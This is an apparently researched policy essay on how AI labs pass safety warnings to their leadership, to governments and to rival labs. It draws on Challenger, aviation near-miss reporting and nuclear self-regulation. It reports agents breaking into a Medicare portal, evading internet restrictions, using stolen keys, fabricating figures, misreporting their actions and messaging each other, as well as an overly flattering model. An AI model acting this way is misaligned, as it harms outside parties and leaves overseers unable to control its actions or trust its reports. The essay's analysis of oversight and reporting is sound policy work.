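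Vaughan better explains why NASA was still flying with that joint in January 1986, but her critics are more convincing about the half hour off the line. Investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident took up her explanation because NASA had again got used to damage, this time from falling foam. A lab needs protection against both failures. Measuring each model against a fixed standard instead of against its predecessor guards against gradual acceptance. It helps against a manager who overrules the safety staff only if someone outside the chain of command hears of it.

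### Warnings at OpenAI

A similar but smaller case occurred at OpenAI in April 2025. Before an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but like the people with doubts at Thiokol, they had no figures to support them. The measured results and the reactions of trial users were good. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users excessively. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the company admitted this in a published review.

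The handling of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best evidence that a warning can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. In internal tests, the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also gave false accounts of what it had done more often than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

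On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which Jain said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI lost a flagship product at an awkward time.

But nearly all of this comes from the company, which was under heavy outside pressure after the summer's break-ins, so the case is little evidence of what it would have done without that pressure. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain also said the bar is particularly high for models that go to users. But the incidents of 2026 happened while labs were training or testing models, before any decision about release.

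OpenAI also stopped training in August, pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. The company acted on this evidence before it judged, on 1 September, that the model had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

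OpenAI learnt in August that one of its agents had entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal, but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). How staff classified the incident determined whom they told. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

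In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents and an internal culture that puts growth and speed above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested those claims yet. If the case goes to trial, internal messages could show who at OpenAI knew what and when, which no voluntary report has shown in full.

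### When the internal path fails

OpenAI asks employees to raise safety concerns in good faith when ordinary discussion has not resolved them. In the same policy, it asks those who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made "with good intent", on sound reasoning and after meaningful debate. That may filter out some weak complaints, but it could also filter out valid ones, since most of the people on the Thiokol call meant well and had debated for hours.

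In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Until recently, OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise it, or risk losing their shares. The signatories asked labs to drop such agreements, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it protects people who report illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal.

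California partly closed that gap with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees from retaliation when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This applies even if the lab has broken no law. The largest labs must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported each month, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not extend to contractors.

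The European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. Lab staff can send evidence in any official EU language and stay anonymous even when they answer follow-up questions. Legal protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act began only in August 2026.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees, contractors and former staff who report dangers to public safety or breaches of law. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

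AIWI, which advises AI staff who are thinking of reporting concerns, warns that going to one's own management is risky. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who reported internally made up over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that an internal channel without legal protection leaves people exposed to retaliation, but not that reporting internally is riskier than reporting outside. Most employees probably complain to their employer first, so they would make up most of the cases even if the risks were equal.

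Outside researchers working in the lab could offer another route. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, and none of the assessors can read its internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

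Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but judged that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The arrangement may well uncover technical problems, but an anxious employee would be unlikely to choose it as a confidential channel.

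### Secrets and false alarms

Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. A full account of how an agent escaped may describe a flaw that nobody has repaired yet, and training methods are valuable to rivals. Since 2016, US law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee worried about something dangerous but legal cannot count on that protection. A workable compromise is for labs to give a regulator the details and the public a summary, provided the regulator has staff who can judge the details.

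False alarms are harder to deal with, because even a good monitor produces many of them. Suppose a lab carries out 10,000 agent runs a day and one is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. If each false alarm takes half an hour to check, staff will spend 25 hours a day on them. A chief executive who received every alarm would soon stop reading them.

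The Challenger disaster can be a misleading example because people remember that the engineers were right, but few remember the launches NASA delayed over worries that came to nothing.

The more harm a mistake could do, the more senior the person deciding should be. Pausing one run for an hour does little harm and is easy to undo, so a junior engineer should be able to do it alone. Someone more senior should decide whether to restart after a serious alert, with the evidence in writing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would put the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed, where Thiokol's engineers thought it belonged. OpenAI was still turning the idea into a framework when it published those guidelines in September.

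### What an outsider can check

The most useful sign that warnings reach the top is dissent on the record. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against the next shuttle launch because foam might again break off the tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them and said so publicly. The two men put their objections in writing and said they would not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. Anyone could see who had objected, who had decided and why. No lab has published a comparable record for a model release, although labs could do so with the trade secrets removed.

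It also matters whether one person is accountable for the decision. OpenAI's framework names the chief executive, and Anthropic's named two officers. Google DeepMind uses a set of councils, which makes it harder to know whom to ask.

Labs could easily publish how long they take to get from a finding to a decision. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, so most of the delay came after the alert. A single incident may be unusual, but a year of such figures would show whether the people who receive alerts can act on them.

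Cases where a warning changed a lab's decision are good evidence only alongside cases where it did not. A lab that reports only the releases it cancelled will look careful no matter how it handles other warnings. OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update was more informative on this point than its announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, because the review described a warning the company had heard and set aside.

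## Getting information from labs to governments

A lab's executives may hear every warning and still not pass any of them on to a government. Before any harm occurs, officials need regular information from labs about what their models can do and how well the labs control them. After an incident, officials also need notification, a report of the specific event sent to a named recipient within a set time. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, makes a similar distinction between continuous sharing and formal reports to a designated authority.

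Test results and incident notices are each of little use without the other. Officials will struggle to judge a notice about a model if they have never seen its test results, and they need notices to learn that an agent has broken into one of their servers.

### Information before an incident

Governments learn about new models most directly by testing them before release, under voluntary agreements with the labs. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and the UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. The testers try a model on hacking or biology tasks and send the lab their findings, but they cannot delay the release.

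The findings can still be useful. According to OpenAI, the American testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 that let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

However, pre-release tests would have missed most of the 2026 incidents, because they came from models in training or internal evaluation. The agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal in June ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Nobody had reason to schedule a pre-release test for that model.

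Written reports can cover such models. Under SB 53, the largest labs must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs may sign to show they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market.

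The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the Commerce Department. The department then proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

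Quarterly reports are slow compared with the pace of AI development. A summary filed at the end of June could not have included OpenAI's judgement on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. Labs need to report a finding like that separately, within a few days. The AI Act requires notice within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ computing operations in training, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

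The outside assessors whom OpenAI agreed to admit in November could see more, since they work in the lab for months. But they are private organisations that publish on terms agreed with OpenAI, and a ministry may have to wait for publication. A government could ask for a clause that lets assessors contact its AI institute directly about an urgent danger.

Labs will probably speak more freely to a testing body that cannot fine them than to a regulator, but a regulator can demand answers and punish false ones. Keeping the information confidential is an easier problem to solve. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public-records law, and EU officials must protect trade secrets.

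Labs may hesitate to report that a model is dangerous because the report could later be used to prove that they knew. In 2022, Congress addressed the same problem for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It barred lawsuits based solely on the submission of a required incident report and kept those reports out of evidence, but victims can still sue over the attack and prove the facts by other means. Similar protection for labs would remove one reason to stay silent without shielding them from liability for harm.

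### Legal duties after an incident

Notification rules differ mainly in what counts as an incident. In all the laws below, the reporting period starts when the lab learns of the event, however long ago it happened.

| Rule | What a lab must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
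| EU Code of Practice | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents | An authority with jurisdiction, such as the police | 24 hours |
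| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US federal law | No general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour | None | None |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets that threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event. Only one clause can apply before serious harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

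The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered more events than California's law. It included cases where a model acted without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the wording close to California's, so the two states cover almost the same small set of events, but New York's deadline for reporting them is much shorter.

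An AI incident may still fall under federal or state rules written for other purposes, and CNA lists several. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety. None of these rules would necessarily apply to an AI agent that enters a foreign government's server and takes no personal data.

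### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices follow up a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov. The administration's new term for their subject is "super intelligence", but they deal with current AI agents.

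The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's stated or implied policies, controls or security measures. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under these definitions, the AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target of an attack as in ordinary cybersecurity rules, and there need not be a victim. According to The National Law Review, the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

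An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the resulting break-in is not primarily a control incident. This distinction is useful to researchers who want to know why an agent misbehaved, but less helpful in the first hours after an incident, when staff may not know whether someone hijacked the agent. The owner of the damaged server needs to hear about the break-in in either case.

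Three of the ten practices deal with reporting. Labs should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through, and give their response teams timelines and transcripts. They should file any reports the law requires. They should then voluntarily send information about incidents and near misses to CAISSI at NIST and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and explain what the agent did without permission and why.

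A lab can ignore these practices without penalty, but Frances Green, a lawyer writing in The National Law Review, expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If courts agree, a lab that kept quiet about a control incident could have trouble defending itself, even though no statute required it to report.

### The Medicare portal

The clearest record of a notification going wrong comes from Australia. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

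OpenAI asked an agent to use published statistics to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At about 4 to 5am on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, and took public and non-public data.

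Other accounts date the access to 18 June, among them EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), which cites Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Time zones probably explain the difference, since it was still late morning on 18 June in San Francisco.

Nobody noticed the Medicare access when it happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched the records of what it described as billions of earlier agent runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, 54 days after the access. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42am on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it at 2.12pm on 11 September, 35 and a half hours after it arrived.

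That was a Friday afternoon. Staff began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing.

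News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. For at least 29 it knew and did not tell Australia, and for the last nine the news was moving through the government. Each delay needs a different remedy. Better monitoring shortens the time to discovery, a reporting duty shortens the lab's delay in telling governments, and an agreed contact point would have cut most of the nine days.

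OpenAI staff probably chose that inbox because they were following the company's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, its rules for reporting flaws it finds in other people's software. The policy prefers vendors' security inboxes, and the email described a "security vulnerability". That routine suits a researcher who has found a flaw but not exploited it, whereas OpenAI's agent had already used the flaw to get in and take files. Bot Mutiny adds that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the matter.

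### Applying the laws to the case

Suppose each rule's clock had started on 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI's security team had the incident on record.

| Rule | Deadline | How late the email would have been | Would the definition cover the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 17 August | 24 days | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 27 August | 14 days | Almost certainly not |
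| New York's RAISE Act | 15 August | 26 days | Almost certainly not |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No legal deadline | Not applicable | Probably |

SB 53 does not cover the case because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Its deception clause does not cover it either, because the agent got past an Australian agency's controls and no published evidence shows that it deceived OpenAI in doing so. New York's law was not yet in force, and it would not have covered the case either.

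The EU's Code comes close because it explicitly covers cyberattacks and sets a five-day limit for reporting them. But the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell this model. It is also debatable whether the theft of aggregate statistics is "serious". The federal practices fit best because they cover uninstructed actions outside the scope the operator set. OpenAI limited the task to published statistics, but the agent ran commands on someone else's server.

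A shorter deadline in any of these laws would therefore have changed little, because the event did not qualify as an incident under most of them. Even where a rule applied, the report would have gone to Brussels, Sacramento or New York. None of the three laws requires a lab to tell a foreign agency that the lab's agent has been inside the agency's system.

Another weakness is that the reporting deadline runs from when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab that searches its old logs carefully takes on duties it could have avoided by not looking. OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed at the Australian parliamentary inquiry that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email, Information Age reports. A reporting duty needs to be paired with a duty to monitor so that labs don't benefit from failing to look.

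Australia is considering making reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents mandatory, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome this. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. To cover a case like this one, a reporting law would have to apply whenever a lab's agent gains unauthorised access to an Australian system, even if no one is harmed. If such a law had required reports within 72 hours, the government would have known by 15 August.

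### OpenAI's own reporting rules

OpenAI published its rules for disclosing such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia and before the Australian public knew of the breach. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

The framework grew out of an argument over how to classify events. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it, and Reuters broke the story in September. The company said the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described in its research, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. By contrast, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in through its ordinary process for security incidents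 and told the public within two days of detecting it. Staff who filed an event under research had no deadline and no list of people to call.

OpenAI said in its defence that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that the company had signed one, the EU's Code of Practice. The objection is only partly fair, because the Code sets firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and an abandoned wiki is very unlikely to qualify as one.

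Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a case of unexpected model behaviour. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, or within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notice to third parties, go on a slow track with no fixed timetable. Staff who disagree about a case can take it to the Safety Advisory Group and then to the company's leadership.

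A case recorded on 12 August that affected nobody outside OpenAI would thus have had to be published by 28 August. The Medicare case would have had no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's assessment, the Hugging Face break-in would also have gone on the slow track.

The slower track exists partly because publishing details of a break-in before the vulnerability is fixed could help others exploit it. In cases involving outsiders, the framework also puts legal, security and notification duties ahead of publication, as Diario TI's *OpenAI crea un marco para informar conductas desalineadas de sus modelos* explains. But OpenAI could delay publication and still promise to tell the victim within, say, three days. Without such a promise, the speed of the investigation determines when the people with the most urgent need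 to know find out.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, a model in training searched public code repositories for exposed credentials, used someone's access key without permission and, when it still lacked the data, made up the figures. In another, models left messages for each other in an internal software repository. These details are useful, and no law required OpenAI to publish them. But the oldest case dated from October 2025, 11 months before the release, and the reports left out the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks.

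OpenAI has said it is also working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until those exist, the framework mainly serves the public, and a government without its own channel learns of an incident when everyone else does.

### Waiting for facts or giving early notice

OpenAI's reason for its silence between August and September was that it wanted to finish investigating before giving the Australian agencies a full account. That reason deserves some weight, because a vague notice can take the recipient days to check. Services Australia needed until Tuesday to confirm even a flaw that OpenAI had described fairly precisely. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' activities, and if it had routinely alerted them on thin evidence,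 many would have searched for problems that didn't exist. An early notice can also become public before a government has a response ready. The tabled messages show Australian staffers worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

OpenAI held the news back for a month to get it right, but what it told recipients about credentials was still wrong. In the September email, it said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. In its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it said the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. A security team would most want to know about exposed passwords and access keys, since it can change them within hours.

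For at least 29 days, OpenAI had a written record of a working way into a government server, but the people who could close it did not have that record. The hole stayed open in the meantime, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Investigators also lose evidence with time, because many organisations delete old server logs on a schedule.

Kwon conceded the point in October, telling the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information" and to use enough channels to reach several parts of a government. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would notify Australian authorities within days or sooner.

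A lab can report both quickly and completely if it reports in stages. Under the EU's Code, the first report can be brief. The lab then updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have sent a first notice on 13 August that named the server, described how the agent got in and said that OpenAI did not yet know what the agent had taken. OpenAI had acted that quickly in July, when it contacted Hugging Face a day after detecting suspicious activity.

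Early notice is the better rule when someone else's system is involved, because the victim can act on very little information. The case for waiting is stronger when an odd result has affected nobody outside the lab and nobody yet understands it. A wait of twelve business days seems reasonable in that case.

### How aviation gets reports of near misses

Reporting laws rarely cover near misses. When OpenAI's agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email but never ran them, no AI law in the United States clearly required a report. American aviation has collected voluntary reports of near misses since 1976.

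In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their approach clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

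The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and offered limited immunity, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA paid NASA, which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Experienced aviation specialists read it and may call the sender with questions. NASA then removes the names and returns the identifying part of the form, stamped with the date, as proof that the sender reported. If the account reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix it.

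FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish the people who send them, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the violation was inadvertent, the person has had no other in the past five years and the report went to NASA within ten days. The violation can still go on the person's record. A pilot who accidentally strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

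NASA also shows people that someone reads their reports by publishing extracts in a monthly newsletter and keeping a public database of the anonymous accounts. By the mid-2020s, NASA had received more than two million reports.

The federal practices of October have some of these features. CAISSI, which would receive the voluntary reports, tests models and does not punish labs. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, and CNA describes a Senate proposal that would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that labs are taking precautions against harm. If that became law, labs would be reporting their own problems to part of the department that regulates them, an arrangement pilots distrusted in 1975. Foreign labs are unlikely to confide in the other recipient, the NSA, because it is an intelligence agency. Labs would also want to know that their voluntary reports will not be used in lawsuits.

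Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but only a handful of labs train the most capable models, so a reader could often guess which lab an account described. Individual researchers would also be harder to protect, because they mostly fear their employer, and immunity from a regulator does not protect a job. An AI reporting system would also need legal protection for employees, and it might have to share detailed accounts only among labs and AI institutes and publish just the lessons.

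ASRS reports can't measure how often near misses happen, because reporting is voluntary. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in one year and report 10 per cent of them. The next year they make 500 but report 30 per cent, because new equipment detects errors automatically and pilots want the immunity that comes with reporting. NASA receives 150 reports instead of 100, even though pilots made half as many errors. NASA warns against using its database to calculate rates. The database helps identify what kinds of things go wrong but is a poor guide to whether flying is becoming safer.

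The same caution applies to comparisons between labs. OpenAI's total of more than 100 notified organisations partly reflects the scale of its review, which it says costs more than $500,000 a day. A rival that reports no cases may have safer agents, or it may not have searched. Anthropic's July disclosure included the number of test runs its staff had examined, which gives a rough rate of about one incident per 47,000 runs. That rate excludes any incidents the search missed.

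## Sharing warnings between competing labs

When a lab finds a flaw in its own safeguards, its rivals often have the same flaw, because the labs train similar models and hire some of the same contractors to test them. But the lab may keep quiet because warning them means admitting a failure, which customers or journalists may hear about. Fear of lawsuits also discourages labs from warning each other, as it does from reporting to governments. Trade secrets matter more when the reader is a competitor, because a useful account of how an agent got past a monitor also reveals how the monitor works.

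Competition law may also limit how labs can respond to a warning. Rivals can generally tell each other about a security flaw, and in 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. But if labs respond to a warning by agreeing to delay their next models, a prosecutor could call that an agreement to restrict supply.

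### What a lab gains by warning a rival

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each know of a flaw in the other's systems. Each flaw has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident unless the lab that knows about it warns the other. A lab that has an accident loses 40 on a common scale, and the other lab loses 20 because customers and lawmakers blame the whole industry. A lab that sends a warning loses 3 through legal work, embarrassment and disclosed secrets. The table shows each lab's expected loss.

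| | Lab B shares | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shares | A loses 3, B loses 3 | A loses 7, B loses 2 |
| Lab A withholds | A loses 2, B loses 7 | A loses 6, B loses 6 |

Whatever Lab B does, Lab A loses 1 less by withholding its warnings. Lab B is in the same position, so both withhold and lose 6 each. They would have lost 3 each if both had shared.

A lab would lose 20 from a rival's accident, and sending the rival a warning reduces that loss by 10 per cent, or 2. The lab therefore gains by sharing if it loses less than 2 in doing so. If a trusted host and some legal protection reduce the loss from sharing from 3 to 1, both labs do better by sharing, even if neither cares about the other. Repeated dealings can encourage sharing even when that loss is still 3. A lab that withholds a warning then gains 1 today, but loses 3 in every later round if its rival finds out and stops sharing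 in return.

With more than two labs, several may have the same warning, and each may wait for another to send it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes preparedness as a public good in the sense that everyone benefits a little, while the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity.

The 20 is the most doubtful number. A lab might expect to win customers from a rival's accident, in which case no host or legal protection would persuade it to help prevent one. But the events of 2026 suggest that the damage does spread to other labs. By September, breaches at several labs had set off an argument about rules for all of them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

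### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979, American nuclear operators learned how badly a rival's accident could hurt them. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to send its other customers clearer instructions. The company still had not done so 18 months later, when the same failure and the same mistake melted about half the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

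A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American operator joined. INPO analyses mishaps at each plant and sends the lessons to all the others. Roughly every two years, it also sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other operators. The team watches the staff at work for about two weeks and checks, among other things, whether the plant has acted on earlier warnings.

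The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not publish its ratings. Its president shows them to the industry's chief executives once a year, which embarrasses the heads of badly run companies in front of their peers. Companies also have a financial interest in safety. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, and a 1975 law makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than private insurance covers.

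*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), political scientist Joseph Rees's book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), takes its title from plant operators' belief that one more accident could shut them all down. Rees credits INPO with a large improvement in safety, but he doesn't think peer pressure was enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the plant's owner, and the owner's top two executives left. In Rees's account, owners took INPO's private criticism seriously because the regulator could punish them more severely.

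Others have been less impressed by self-regulation. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a chemical-industry programme that had no real penalties at the time, and found in 2000 that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members did. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to INPO's secrecy and sued for the event reports that INPO gave the NRC in confidence, but lost in 1992. INPO's inspectors have also missed serious damage, as have the NRC's. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a hole that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which both groups of inspectors had failed to notice. The NRC also tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

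AI labs meet some of INPO's conditions. There are few of them, their systems share weaknesses, and the public tends to judge them together. But American electricity companies in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant was not helping a competitor. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff. They have no mutual insurer that bases premiums on peer reviews, and no American law gives a regulator the NRC's power to license a lab or shut it down. An AI version of INPO would therefore resemble Responsible Care more than INPO until a government backed it with enforcement power.

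### What the labs have now

The labs' closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several of them founded in July 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members did not include xAI or any Chinese lab.

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy and skill at hacking. The weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, all related to safety or security. For example, a lab may use a rival's warning to improve its monitoring, but not to increase its sales.

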